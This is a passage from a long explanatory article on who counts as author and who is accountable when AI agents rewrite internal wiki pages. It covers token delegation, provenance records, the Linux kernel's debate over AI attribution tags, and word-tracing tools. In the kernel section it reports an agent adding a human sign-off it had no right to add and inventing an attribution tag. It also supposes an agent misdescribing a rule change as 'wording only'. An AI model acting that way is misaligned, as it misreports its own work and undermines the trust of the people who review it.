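# Authorship, ownership and accountability when AI agents rewrite internal documents

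## Internal documents, their owners and what an agent edit changes

Internal documents are the pages an organisation writes for its own staff, such as policies, how-to guides, onboarding notes, and runbooks, which are step-by-step instructions for running or repairing a system. Companies usually keep them in shared software where many people can edit the same page, including Notion, Guru, Atlassian's Confluence, and Microsoft's SharePoint and Word. Until recently people made nearly every change, but AI agents now make some of them. An agent here is an AI system that uses software tools to open and edit documents itself, rather than returning text for a person to paste in.

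People use internal documents so that they don't have to ask anyone. A new shop clerk who wants to know whether she can refund a £700 coat looks up the refund policy and follows it without checking with the finance department. If she had to check, the page would be of little use. A wrong sentence there does more harm than one in an email, because it stays on the page and everyone who looks up the policy acts on it.

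Some staff now ask an agent instead of opening the page. LeMagIT's *Notion se positionne en « base de connaissances » augmentée à l'IA* describes Smilers, an agent that Notion built for its own employees. It answers questions about things like forgotten badges and lost laptops, using the pages Notion treats as its "source of truth". Atlassian reports that an onboarding agent at one customer, Sprout Social, handles roughly 80% of new hires' questions. An employee who gets a rule this way may never see the page's edit history, which shows who changed each version and when, and is unlikely to notice if something is wrong.

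### Five roles that one person used to fill

Suppose Priya owns a retailer's refund-approval page, which includes the sentence "Refunds over £500 need approval from the duty manager." She saw that the shops needed the rule, worked out the wording, typed it, decided it was ready and published it.

Later her colleague Tom asks an agent to tidy forty policy pages, including this one. The agent changes the sentence to "Refunds over £500 should have a manager's approval." Months afterwards a clerk pays an £1,800 refund with a stockroom manager's approval. The customer was not entitled to the money, and somebody traces the mistake to the page.

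| Role | What someone in it does | Priya's original page | Tom's tidy-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | Asks for the change, or sets up the schedule or trigger that causes it | Priya | Tom |
| Author | Produces the wording or the ideas | Priya | Priya for the £500 rule, the agent for the new wording |
| Editor | Changes the stored text | Priya | The agent |
| Approver | Accepts this particular change, before or after it takes effect | Priya | Nobody, unless Tom's glance at the agent's closing message counts |
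| Page owner | Keeps the page correct and answers questions about it | Priya | Priya |

Organisations separated these jobs long before AI. For example, a director dictates and an assistant types, or a legal team signs off a contract template that someone else drafted. Ordinary wiki pages rarely needed this separation, since one employee did all the jobs in ten minutes. The last row is awkward because Priya's name is the only one on the page, and she took no part in the change.

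Software also tends to keep the same listed owner for a document even as agents take over the work. Guru, whose pages are short entries called cards, lets its agents draft and publish cards, archive them in bulk, and add or remove collaborators on a draft, but they cannot remove the draft's owner.

Four things can go missing when an agent edits a page. *Authorship* means having produced the wording or the ideas of a text. *Attribution* is the record of which person or agent made a change, typically a line in the edit history. *Provenance* is the record of where content came from and what happened to it afterwards. For example, it could show that the £500 limit came from a finance meeting, that Priya wrote the sentence stating it, and that an agent reworded the sentence in a batch of forty. *Accountability* means being the person who must explain the page's content, correct it, and bear the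 consequences if it is wrong.

In everyday talk, "it's Priya's page" covers all four. That does no harm while Priya does all the work, but after Tom's request the four need to be distinguished. The edit history could correctly name the agent, making attribution complete, while nobody knows where the £500 came from. Priya could be accountable for a sentence she did not author. Even a flawless provenance record would not by itself make anyone answerable for the £1,800, though theories of accountability differ on this.

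### What colleagues read into a human edit

When an edit history shows a name and a date, people infer more than the entry records. If it lists Priya on 3 March, a supervisor will assume that she read at least the paragraph she changed that day, that she would have noticed if it conflicted with how the shops actually work, and that she'll remember something about it if asked. People make these assumptions because changing a sentence used to require a person to look at it.

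The inference was never completely safe. People run find-and-replace across a whole site, fix a comma on a page they haven't read, paste in last year's policy, or leave the company. Still, it held often enough for organisations to build habits on it, and software companies sell products on the same assumption. Atlassian's *Shareholder Letter Q4 FY26* gives an invented example of a good answer from its AI, which directs an employee to the engineer who owns a service as the "fastest path to an answer". That is good advice only if the owner knows what is happening with the service. Pages without an active owner were already a nuisance before agents began rewriting any. Microsoft has built an administration agent for SharePoint that looks for sites with no owner or no activity, according to Petri's *Microsoft SharePoint Gets New Agentic Capabilities and Governance Tools*.

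An agent edit may not carry the information that a human edit did, because no person need have read the page. Agents in Confluence do take in the page as context before they act on it, and a current model probably understands the refund sentence about as well as most employees do. But Tom asked for forty tidy pages and may have opened none of them. If the supervisor asks him why "the duty manager" became "a manager", he can tell her little beyond what he requested.

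The text itself doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote it, either. Guru advertises that a card its agent drafts "looks like a card your team made by hand". That's a fair selling point for layout, but it gives a clerk one less clue when deciding how far to rely on a rule.

However, an agent can leave a fuller record of its edits than a person does. Notion's *Introducing Custom Agents* promises logged runs that show what triggered the agent and which actions it took, and no such log exists for Priya's edit on 3 March. But Notion keeps the log with the agent, for the people who manage that agent, while the clerk is looking at the refund page. How much of this record appears on the page depends on how each product labels agent edits.

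### Three ways an agent comes to edit a page

How much any person knows about an agent's edit depends heavily on what set the agent going.

Often a person asks the agent for an edit. In Confluence, users mention an agent on the page or in a comment, as they would tag a colleague, and it makes the change there. Microsoft's *Agent Mode in Word for Enhanced document editing* (2025) describes a user starting the edit in a chat, clarifying the request along the way, and then reviewing a summary of the changes in the document. When someone works like this on a single open page, the result is fairly close to a human edit, because a person who cares about the page is sitting in front of it. The resemblance weakens as the job grows and the person sees less of it. One of Guru's sample requests is to reorganise a set of cards into folders by region, and Atlassian promises that its agents will move a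 page forward "while you're in a meeting". Tom's tidy-up is another example, since he prompted it but saw very little of it.

Other edits happen on a schedule or in response to an event. Notion's *What are Custom Agents?* distinguishes the company's standard assistant, Notion Agent, which works on demand, from Custom Agents, which run in the background once someone has set them up. The trigger can be a time (such as every day at midnight), a new comment, a changed database entry, a Slack message, or an emoji reaction to one. Notion lists "knowledge maintenance" among the uses. The requester is whoever configured the trigger, possibly a year earlier, and that person has no particular reason to be thinking about refunds when the agent rewrites the refund page.

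Two other features described in Notion's documentation make the requester harder to identify. People without access to an agent can still trigger it by posting in a Slack channel it monitors, so the colleague whose message started a run may not know the agent exists. One Custom Agent can also hand part of its job to another that has its own instructions and access.

The remaining case is an outside agent that works through a connector, which is software that lets one application read and write inside another. Atlassian's connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for linking AI models to tools. The connector lets agents running in Claude, ChatGPT or the code editor Cursor change the live Confluence page rather than a copy. Tom could have run the entire tidy-up this way without opening Confluence. His request and the agent's steps would normally be in one company's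 system and the altered pages in another's, so whoever investigates the refund would have to find and match two records.

In practice the cases overlap, as with Claude agents inside Notion, which are outside agents doing mostly background work. Anthropic's *Q&A* on them reports about 18,000 agents, which had taken a total of about 140,000 steps. About 90% of the turns were automations triggered by a Notion page, a Slack message or a schedule, and the rest were direct chat. The sample covers one company's agents in one product, and other products may differ, but it suggests that an employee typing a request and watching the result is not the typical case.

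### How common this is

By late 2026, agents that edit shared documents are ordinary office software. Confluence has had custom agents since May 2024, and Atlassian says they are invoked more than 5 million times a month. For the company's whole platform, Benzinga's *Atlassian Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript* gives a latest figure of more than 10 million "human–agent collaborations" a month, double the level six months earlier. Use through the connector has grown faster. According to Atlassian, the connector and a related command-line tool passed 1 million monthly users in the quarter to June 2026, and the number of Confluence pages and Jira work items (Jira is Atlassian's task tracker) that came in through the connector rose nearly fourfold from the previous quarter.

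WinBuzzer's *Notion Launches Developer Platform for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Notion released Custom Agents in February 2026 and that its customers had built 1 million of them by May. The same launch opened Notion more widely to outside agents. Guru's publishing agents are available to all its customers.

Microsoft has the widest reach. In April, Microsoft's *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026) announced that Copilot, its AI assistant, could take multi-step actions directly in documents, and called this the new default experience. By July, Microsoft 365 Copilot had more than 30 million paid seats, a figure from chief executive Satya Nadella reported in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Reports Strong Q4 as Azure Crosses $100 Billion, Revenue Rises 18%*. In October the company gave no new total, but it disclosed that daily users had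 grown more than fivefold in a year and that automated tasks had nearly doubled since July, as Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*.

Microsoft also expanded SharePoint's AI features quickly. In September 2025 it offered only a preview, which Microsoft's *Introducing Knowledge Agent (preview)* (2025) described as a tool that could point site owners to stale pages and broken links and generate new pages on request. By March 2026 the company had replaced it with a broader feature that plans whole sites, pages and lists from a description, according to THE Journal's *SharePoint Introduces Agentic AI Building and Governance Tools* (2026). A panel for creating and editing pages by prompt followed between April and June. Microsoft's *Create and edit SharePoint pages with Copilot-powered AI* (2026) said the panel would be on by default for page editors with a Copilot licence.

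These numbers all come from companies with a product to sell, and none of them counts edits to existing pages. An invocation may be only a question, a customer can build an agent and never run it, and a paid seat means only that somebody could use the feature. The connector figure comes closest, but Atlassian gives no starting number and combines pages with Jira tasks. So we can't tell from these numbers what share of a typical company's policies an agent has already rewritten. They do suggest that Tom's request isn't unusual. He needs no special project or budget, only software that many offices already pay for.

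Someone at the retailer has to account for the £1,800, and they first need to know whose edit it was. Tom asked for it, the agent made it, and the page has Priya's name on it. Next they need to find out which words changed, since the page looks much as it did and still includes the £500 limit. They also need to know why the agent made the change. It may have taken "duty manager" for needless detail, copied the phrasing of another policy in the batch, or followed something in Tom's instructions. Finally, someone has to answer for the loss, and at the moment that is Priya, who may only now be learning about the rewrite.

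## Whose name goes on an edit made by an agent

Whoever investigates the £1,800 refund will look in the page's edit history for the change from "the duty manager" to "a manager". Beside it they may find Tom's name, the name the retailer gave his agent (say, "Policy Tidier"), both names, or only a label such as "AI was used". Each convention leaves different questions unanswered.

| What the entry shows | Whom to ask about the change | Which pages a faulty model touched | How closely to review the page |
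|---|---|---|---|
| "Tom" | Tom | No way to tell, because agent edits look like Tom's typing | Misleading, because readers will assume Tom read the sentence |
| "Policy Tidier" | Nobody in particular | Every page the agent edited, but not which model it was running on | Closely, with no hint of what a person checked |
| "Policy Tidier for Tom" | Tom | The same as for the agent's name alone | Closely, since Tom may not have looked |
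| "AI was used" | Nobody, unless a person's name appears as well | Every page any AI touched | Closely, as long as the label is rare |

Using the requester's name alone is reasonable, but it makes the agent's edits hard to find later. Tom chose to use the agent, and people sign letters without naming their word processor. It is also the default when an agent works through Tom's login, so many companies have probably adopted it without deciding to. But suppose the retailer discovers in the autumn that one model tends to soften rules, as it did when it changed "need" to "should" on the refund page. Tom's name is on the forty pages the agent tidied and on everything he typed himself, and the same is true for each colleague who used the agent, so someone would have to read all of it to find the softened rules.

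If the edits carry only the agent's name, the investigator can find the forty pages quickly but doesn't know who wanted them tidied or why. The name also doesn't reliably identify which model made the edits, because an administrator or vendor can replace the one behind Policy Tidier without changing the name.

Showing both names fixes most of this and requires only one extra field. But two names side by side look like joint work, and "Policy Tidier for Tom" could describe an hour of careful drafting or a one-line request.

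The general label gives readers a reason to be careful but little other information. Once agents do most of the editing, nearly every page has the label, so it no longer helps readers decide which pages to check.

### Why publishers refuse to list an AI as an author

Academic publishers faced a similar question when researchers began naming chatbots as co-authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires an author to have contributed substantially to the work, helped draft or revise it, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for it. It tells journals not to list chatbots as authors because a chatbot cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on good practice, gives the same reason and adds that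 an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licences. Both bodies expect human authors to disclose how they used AI.

These rules reserve the word "author" for someone who both produced the text and answers for it, so a model can write a paragraph without being its author. An entry in an edit history can attribute the new refund sentence to Policy Tidier without making the agent answerable for the loss, so the publishers' reasoning doesn't justify leaving the agent out. It does count against naming the agent alone, because then the entry includes nobody who could answer for the text.

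### How a name gets into the edit history

A wiki can only show the identity that reaches it. For Tom's tidy-up, the steps are roughly these:

1. Tom makes his request. The agent's software obtains a token, a piece of data that it presents in place of a password.
2. The agent sends the new refund sentence to the wiki with the token attached.
3. The wiki reads an identity from the token and checks whether that identity may edit the page.
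4. The wiki saves a new version and copies the identity into the edit history.

If the token names only Tom, the wiki can't detect that an agent did the work. If it names both Tom and the agent but the history has room for only one name, the wiki drops the other when it records the edit.

Many applications use a standard called OAuth to give one another limited access. An extension from 2020, RFC 8693, defines a way to name two parties in one token. The agent's software sends the company's login server a *subject token*, which represents Tom, and an *actor token*, which represents the agent. The server checks whether this agent may act for Tom. Tom's own token can include a list of permitted actors for this purpose, in a field called `may_act`. If the server agrees, it returns a new token with contents such as:

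```
{
  "sub": "tom",
  "act": { "sub": "policy-tidier" },
  "aud": "company-wiki",
  "scope": "edit-pages"
}
```

Here `sub` is the subject, the person whose authority is being used, and `act` is the agent using it. The other two fields limit where the token works and what it permits. RFC 8693 calls this *delegation*, because the agent keeps its own identity while acting for Tom. Under *impersonation*, the token names only Tom, so the agent's edits can't be distinguished from his in the wiki. The standard allows both, so a company that has adopted token exchange may still have many history entries that name only Tom.

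The format can also record Policy Tidier passing part of its job to another agent. The outer `act` field then identifies the agent now doing the work, with Policy Tidier nested inside it. Under the standard, the wiki should base its access decision only on the subject and the current actor. Earlier actors are included for information, which someone reconstructing the edit needs.

Scheduled runs are harder to attribute because no person is present when the agent starts. The subject might be whoever configured the schedule, provided the company still holds valid authority from them. Otherwise the agent acts under its own identity, and someone has to look up the requester in the agent's settings.

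Two common shortcuts erase the distinction. One is the shared *service account*, which belongs to software rather than to a person. If the retailer runs all its automation through an account called "wiki-bot", Tom's tidy-up, a nightly update of the staff phone list and a monthly finance report all appear as wiki-bot's work, and the history doesn't show who requested each edit or which agent made it.

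The other shortcut is a borrowed login. When an agent works in Tom's open browser, or with an access token he created for himself, its edits appear under his name. The result is worse if Priya set up the team's connector with her own token, because Tom's tidy-up would then appear under her name. An investigator would have written evidence that Priya weakened her own rule. Matching the edit times against the agent's logs might clear her, if the logs still exist and somebody checks them.

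### The full record for Tom's edit

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a vocabulary for this kind of record in 2013. The vocabulary, PROV, links *entities* (such as a version of a page), *activities* (such as a tidy-up run) and *agents*. PROV uses "agent" for anyone or anything that bears some responsibility, so Tom and Policy Tidier are both agents in its sense. Three of its relations matter most here:

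- `wasAttributedTo` links an entity to an agent. Version 15 of the refund page `wasAttributedTo` Policy Tidier.
- `wasAssociatedWith` links an activity to an agent that had some responsibility for it. The tidy-up run `wasAssociatedWith` Policy Tidier.
- `actedOnBehalfOf` links one agent to another whose authority it used. Policy Tidier `actedOnBehalfOf` Tom.

The last relation means much the same as the `act` field in the token. Under W3C's definition, the party on whose behalf someone acts keeps some responsibility for the outcome, but PROV doesn't specify how much.

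With invented details filled in, a full attribution record for the refund page might look like this:

| Field | Entry | In PROV |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 15, replacing 14 | Version 15 `wasDerivedFrom` version 14 |
| Time | 9 June, 14:12 | Time at which the run generated version 15 |
| Changed by | Policy Tidier | Version 15 `wasAttributedTo` Policy Tidier |
| Run | Tidy-up 0609, covering forty pages | Version 15 `wasGeneratedBy` the run, which `wasAssociatedWith` Policy Tidier |
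| Requester | Tom, by typed request | Policy Tidier `actedOnBehalfOf` Tom |
| Model and tool | Exact model version and the software running it | Additional attributes of Policy Tidier |
| Approver | None | No statement |
| Page owner | Priya, not notified | No standard relation |

The run number lets the investigator go straight from the refund page to the other thirty-nine. The approver row needs an explicit "none" because a missing statement in PROV could mean either that nobody approved the change or that somebody did and the software failed to record it.

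Even this record covers only the page version as a whole. It doesn't show that Priya wrote the £500 limit and the agent kept it, or why the agent dropped "duty".

### What current products show

Several products now show both names. In Copilot Pages, shared pages where people work alongside Microsoft's assistant, a reader can hover over the profile picture beside a paragraph to see who wrote it. According to Microsoft, generated text has Copilot's name and icon, along with the name of the person who prompted it. Selecting the picture shows the date and time. The investigator would then know to talk to Tom. But "Copilot" is the name of a whole product, so the label would do little to help them identify a faulty model.

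Confluence lists agents as contributors to pages they helped create or update. Atlassian also promises that an agent working on someone's behalf will appear next to the person who invoked it. That works well for Tom's typed request, but it is less clear whose name would appear if a schedule had triggered the agent.

The most detailed description is in *Version Coauthor* from Pimcore, a platform that companies use to manage product data and web content. In Pimcore, the human who owns the chat session remains the version's user, and a separate coauthor field names the agent. Colleagues see a "Co-authored by" tag in the list of versions. The software takes the agent's name from the stored chat session that the token belongs to, and it searches only that user's sessions. An agent therefore cannot put a different name on its work by including one in the edit.

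Pimcore's records are less reliable for outside agents. Agents that connect with a personal access token get a different coauthor type, and the software records whatever name the connecting program supplies. Any program can supply any name, so Pimcore advises customers to treat the name as information rather than verified identity. Bulk changes that run as background jobs get no coauthor at all, so a forty-page tidy-up run this way would appear as Tom's alone.

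Google Docs and Word have less room for a second name in their underlying data. For each revision of a Docs file, Google Drive's programming interface reports only the last user who modified it. Word's file format stores one author name with each tracked insertion or deletion, and the program making the change supplies that name, so it could be "Tom", "Copilot" or anything else. Unless the vendor adds its own label, an agent that edits through Tom's login will leave only Tom's name.

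### The Linux kernel's argument over a label

The best-documented dispute about labelling AI edits concerns software code. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, send proposed changes called patches to maintainers, who decide whether to accept them. An accepted patch enters a permanent public history, with short lines called tags that name the people involved. Companies rarely debate in public how to label edits to their wikis, so the kernel dispute is a useful comparison, even though code differs from office pages in ways that matter for the argument.

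The question became pressing in 2025, when the kernel developer Sasha Levin described using a large language model (LLM) to generate a patch. The disclosure surprised even the maintainer who had accepted the patch, according to LWN, a news site that covers Linux development. Another developer soon proposed a "Generated-by" tag. The project eventually chose "Assisted-by" and, in *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, asked contributors to follow the tag with the agent's name and the model version. A human still had to sign off the patch, so the kernel had in effect adopted the both-names convention and added the model.

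In *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (1 July 2026), Christian Brauner asked what anyone did with all the detail in the attribution tag. He complained that the kernel's history was turning into free advertising for AI companies, and proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Reviewers would still know to take care.

Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. If a court ruled against a particular model on copyright, the project could find the changes that model might have tainted. It could also find a model's changes if the model turned out to be prone to certain security flaws. Corbet would not guess whether either use would prove worthwhile.

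The next day Jeff Layton, in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, proposed dropping the tag completely. Layton argued that not everyone followed the rule and that nobody had explained why the project wanted the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, objected that the tag was a signal for deciding "how do I review this patch", because a maintainer needed to evaluate a model's work differently from a person's. Kroah-Hartman had no interest in statistics and didn't care what name the tag contained.

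Laurent Pinchart (2026) then drew perhaps the most useful distinction in the thread, between telling reviewers about AI help and recording it permanently. Reviewers need to know when the patch arrives, and an ordinary sentence in the covering email would be enough. A searchable tag in the permanent history works better for tracing bugs later or comparing bug rates with and without AI. Pinchart slightly preferred to keep this information out of the history.

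Other reviewers thought the tag recorded the wrong thing. David Hildenbrand (2026) pointed out that it showed a contributor had used a model, but not how. Boris Burkov (2026) listed seven levels of help, from having a model write the whole patch in one go to learning something from the AI overview above Google search results. Burkov tagged a patch only if a model had written it, fearing that a broader rule would put the tag on nearly everything.

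Konstantin Ryabitsev, in a reply to Corbet (2026), proposed the tag "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which an agent could fill in itself. In an exchange with Lorenzo Stoakes (2026), Darrick Wong wanted submitters to note which parts of a patch a machine had helped with, for example only the message describing it.

Corbet circulated Brauner's shorter tag for agreement on 22 July, and a later copy of the Linux kernel documentation includes it. The example, which had named a Claude model, now reads "Assisted-by: LLM", without Ryabitsev's extra detail. Because the tag no longer identifies the model, a search for one model's work would return every tagged patch.

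The shorter tag was settled policy for only a few months. The kernel's annual Maintainers Summit agreed to drop it on 8 October, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). About 10% of changes in the latest development cycle had the tag (1,884 of 18,533), while one maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors were using LLMs. Levin posted a patch on 9 October to remove the rule from the documentation, and on 16 October Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still described the removal as a proposal.

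The 10% and 90% figures count different things, so the gap between them is weaker evidence of nondisclosure than it looks. A contributor who uses a model only to explore unfamiliar code is among the 90% but may never submit a patch that Burkov would tag. At least one maintainer was also stripping the tags before accepting patches. Still, almost everyone involved thought many contributors were failing to disclose.

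They disagreed about why contributors left out the tag. When Corbet asked contributors to the documentation about the source of their work, they tended to apologise and add the tag from then on, which suggests that many didn't know the rule. Vlastimil Babka argued in a thread with Stoakes that nobody can prove an untagged patch came from a model, so the rule penalises people who are honest. Pinchart replied that concealment has consequences too, because maintainers stop trusting a contributor they think has deceived them.

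Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, rejected the idea of judging people by their tools. In the reply Linux Stans quotes, he wrote, "I expect people to understand what they are doing." Summit attendees still wanted contributors to explain how they made a patch, and suggested doing so in the covering email. For example, the description of one of Torvalds's own patch series that month gave reviewers far more information than "Assisted-by: LLM" would. It explained that an AI assistant, Claude Code, had produced the code, the tests, the review and the first draft of the text under his direction.

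### Which of these arguments apply inside a company

The kernel's worst difficulty was relying on contributors to disclose AI use. A company can mostly avoid this because its wiki can label an edit from the agent's token, even if Tom forgets to mention the agent. The kernel's experience is still relevant when staff paste in text from a chat window or an agent uses a person's login. If labelled pages attract extra scrutiny, Babka's point applies, and employees have a reason to paste text in themselves instead of letting the agent make the edit.

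Asking agents to label their own work is not a good substitute. According to Phoronix's *Linux Kernel Developers Consider Adding AGENTS.md To Help Guide AI/LLM Agents*, Levin tried two agents on the kernel without giving them a file of project instructions. One added a human sign-off, which it had no right to do, and made up its own attribution tag. The other added no attribution. Both followed the rules when given the file. The test covered only two agents, but a label that depends on the agent having read the right file will sometimes be missing.

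The advertising complaint matters little in a private edit history, where the model's name can go in a field that most readers never open. Theodore Ts'o raised a bigger problem in a thread with Mauro Carvalho Chehab (2026), which is that some kernel developers use unreleased models whose names aren't public. A company may likewise not know which version its vendor was running on 9 June. It can at least record the agent's name, the run and the exact time, and ask the vendor for the version if it needs it.

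Kroah-Hartman's defence of the tag assumed that a maintainer reads each patch before accepting it. On many wikis, the refund page changes as soon as the agent saves it, and the next person to read the sentence may be a clerk with a customer waiting. A wiki edit also has no covering email where Tom could have explained it, so a later reader can find the information only in the permanent history. Pinchart's mild preference for keeping it out of that history therefore doesn't suit a wiki.

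Corbet's argument for recording the model is stronger for office pages than it was for the kernel. Developers compile and test code, so some faults show up quickly, but no error appears when an edit changes a refund rule from compulsory to advisory. If the retailer learns that a model has been softening rules, it will want to find every page that model edited, whichever agent was running on it. A search for "AI was used" could return most of the wiki. A search for Policy Tidier would miss edits by other agents and, if Policy Tidier had changed models, would also return pages the faulty model never edited.

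However, the model may not be at fault. Ts'o noted that the software around a model now matters as well as the model itself, and Policy Tidier's own instructions could have caused it to soften the rule. In that case the retailer would need to search by the agent's name. It can't know in advance which search it will need, so it makes sense to store both the model and the agent, and show readers only "Policy Tidier for Tom".

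Ryabitsev's idea of recording how someone used the model is also worth borrowing, but with some caution, because the platform can verify Tom's identity and the agent's but not a description of the work. Policy Tidier might well have described its change to the refund page as "wording only", and Tom would have had no reason to doubt it.

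## Tracing which words came from whom after a rewrite

An entry in the edit history covers a whole page, but most pages have more than one writer. Priya wrote some of the sentences on the refund page, colleagues added others, and agents have since reworded several. To find out where a particular rule came from, someone has to trace its words back through the earlier versions, a chain called the text's *lineage*.

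Tom's tidy-up left "Refunds over £500" alone, so Priya's sentence is still fairly easy to recognise. For a harder test, suppose Policy Tidier had rewritten it twice instead:

| Version | Sentence | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's original | "Refunds over £500 need approval from the duty manager." | |
| June rewrite | "The duty manager must approve any refund above £500." | None |
| September rewrite | "A manager must approve refunds of £500 or more." | Any manager can approve, and a refund of exactly £500 now needs approval |

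After the June rewrite, the shops would work as before. The September rewrite keeps the structure of the June sentence, but it would allow a stockroom manager to approve the £1,800 refund. Ideally, a tracing tool would connect the June sentence to Priya and prompt somebody to check the September one.

### Version comparison and blame

Most document software stores each version of a page and compares two versions to work out what changed. The comparison, called a *diff*, finds runs of text that occur in both versions in the same order. It marks anything else in the old version as deleted and anything else in the new version as added. A diff doesn't show how the change was made, so a person who corrects one typo and an agent that regenerates the whole page leave the same diff if the resulting text is the same.

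Programmers also use *blame*, a command that prints a file with a name beside each line. In Git, the version-control system most of them use, the name is that of the last person to modify the line, and the command gives no information about deleted or replaced lines. This helps find who introduced a bug, but it hides everyone who worked on the line earlier. The problem is worse in prose, because a text file often stores a whole paragraph as one line, so someone who corrects a comma gets credit for the entire paragraph.

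Google Docs has a milder equivalent called "Show Editors", which lists who has edited a selected passage, with each person's latest edit and its time (Google, 2021). Priya's name might stay on that list after an agent's rewrite, but the names alone don't show who added the £500 figure.

After the June rewrite, blame lists Policy Tidier as the author of the entire refund rule. After the September rewrite, it lists Policy Tidier again, with a later date. Blame doesn't show that the June edit was harmless while the September edit changed who can approve a refund. A diff shows the September change to anyone who opens it, but the amount of highlighting doesn't indicate how important the change is. A word-by-word diff that ignores capitals marks six new words in June and five in September.

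When an agent regenerates a full page, text that comes back word for word still matches, so a diff leaves it with its original authors. But an agent asked to tidy a page will often reword as it goes, and one altered word per paragraph is enough for blame to credit the agent with the whole page. A diff also keeps only matches that stay in order, so a section the agent moves can appear as deleted in one place and new in another.

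Git can search for lines copied between files, but by default it requires at least 40 matching letters and digits. Priya's sentence has 44, so even a complete rule can be close to the minimum.

Programmers faced a similar problem before AI. When somebody reformatted an entire codebase, the `git blame` command then listed that person as the last to change nearly every line. Git can now ignore chosen changes when it attributes lines. Chromium's *git-hyper-blame* does the same, and puts an asterisk beside each line where it has skipped a change. With an equivalent tool for its wiki, the retailer could ignore all of Policy Tidier's runs when tracing who wrote what.

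However, the software then has to guess which old line became each new one. Rhoden, who wrote a patch adding this option to Git, warned that a guessed line "may still be incorrect". Chromium recommends its tool for minor changes such as formatting and renaming, where a wrong guess is less likely. A correct guess would restore Priya's name after the June rewrite, as the investigator wants, but after the September rewrite it would put her name beside "£500 or more", a rule she never wrote.

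### Measuring whether it is still the same sentence

Another approach is to give each sentence a permanent identity and let its wording change. Joubert (2026), in *WPTokens*, tracked nearly 65 million sentences through the history of French Wikipedia this way. When an editor changes a page, the software measures the distance between old and new sentences:

d(a, b) = 1 − 2M / (|a| + |b|)

Here M is the number of characters the two sentences share in matching runs, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The distance ranges from 0 for identical sentences to 1 for sentences with nothing in common. If the distance is 0.5 or less, the software treats the new sentence as an update of the old one. Otherwise it records a deletion and an addition.

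The formula gets the two rewrites of the refund page the wrong way round. Priya's sentence has 54 characters and the June sentence has 52, with 16 in matching runs, so the distance is about 0.70. The software would record Priya's rule as deleted and a new one as added. The September sentence has 47 characters and shares 36 with June's, a distance of about 0.27, so it would count as an ordinary update.

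Joubert has not yet calibrated the 0.5 threshold against human judgements, but changing it would not help here. With any value high enough to attribute the June sentence to Priya, the method would also attribute the September one to her. Joubert designed the method for studying how Wikipedia editors interact, and it compares the spelling of sentences, not the rules they state. When an editor splits a sentence, only one half keeps the old identity. A sentence moved to another page gets a new identity, which matters if an agent is reorganising forty pages.

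### Following individual words

*WikiWho* (Flöck and Acosta, 2014) presents a method for tracing each word of a Wikipedia article to the edit that introduced it. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Who Wrote That?* browser extension now uses this method. Readers can point at text in an article to highlight everything by the same author, or click it to see the edit it came from.

Flöck (2016), in *Making Social Dynamics and Content Evolution Transparent in Collaboratively Written Text*, describes the data structure. It is a graph with four layers, linking each version of a page to its paragraphs, each paragraph to its sentences, and each sentence to its *tokens*, which are words, punctuation marks or pieces of wiki markup. Every link also records a position. The software never removes anything from the graph, so deleted text remains available for matching. When somebody saves a new version, the algorithm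 works down through the layers:

1. It splits the page into paragraphs and looks for identical ones in all earlier versions. The words in any paragraph it finds keep their original authors.
2. It splits the remaining paragraphs into sentences and searches for those in the same way.
3. It splits the remaining sentences into tokens and runs an ordinary diff against the unmatched tokens of the previous version. Tokens that match keep their authors, and the new version gets the credit for the rest.

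In Flöck's example, a page begins as "One house." An editor adds "Two trees." and a later editor changes that to "Three trees." The algorithm finds "One house." intact, compares the other two sentences, and credits the later editor only with "Three".

Because the search covers every earlier version, the method also handles deleted text that someone later restores. If an agent removes one of Priya's paragraphs and a colleague puts it back a month later, the method still credits Priya, whereas a plain diff between neighbouring versions would credit the colleague.

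The computing required is unlikely to stop a company from tracing who wrote which words. For *TokTrack*, Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta (2017) processed 5.3 million English Wikipedia articles, with 451 million versions between them, in about 25 days on one virtual server, and a typical company wiki is far smaller.

To test the algorithm's accuracy, Flöck chose six random tokens from each of 40 Wikipedia articles. Three researchers searched the page histories by hand for the version where each token first appeared, and paid online workers then checked many of their answers. On the 218 tokens left after exclusions, the algorithm identified the correct version 95% of the time, compared with 77% for the leading rival. The algorithm was just as accurate on articles with more than 10,000 versions.

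The 95% figure probably wouldn't hold for a page that an agent rewords every month. Flöck's test used human edits, and the researchers replaced three tokens whose origin they couldn't agree on. They disagreed partly because the surrounding words had changed so much, bit by bit, that nobody could say whether a token was "still the same token". Flöck acknowledged that leaving out the disputed tokens may have improved the score slightly. Such cases were rare in Wikipedia's history, but repeated rewriting by agents would produce many more.

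Paraphrase defeats the method more directly. As Flöck and colleagues define it, a token is a fixed string of characters, so "above" is new even when it replaces "over", and "approve" has no connection to "approval". If nothing else on the page had changed, the words of the September sentence would have these origins:

| Words in "A manager must approve refunds of £500 or more." | Blame | WikiWho |
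|---|---|---|
| "manager" | September rewrite | Priya |
| "must approve" and "£500" | September rewrite | June rewrite |
| "A", "refunds of" and "or more" | September rewrite | September rewrite |

This is more informative than blame. An investigator who clicks on "or more" goes straight to the September run, which did change the rule. But the method attributes "£500" to the agent, even though Priya had already written that figure. The June rewrite moved the figure from the start of the sentence to the end and moved "the duty manager" the other way. A diff can keep only matches that stay in order, so it kept the longer phrase and treated the figure as new.

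Priya gets credit for "manager" but not for the limit. Ignoring word order wouldn't solve this in general, because an agent could also have written "five hundred pounds".

### Agent Trace

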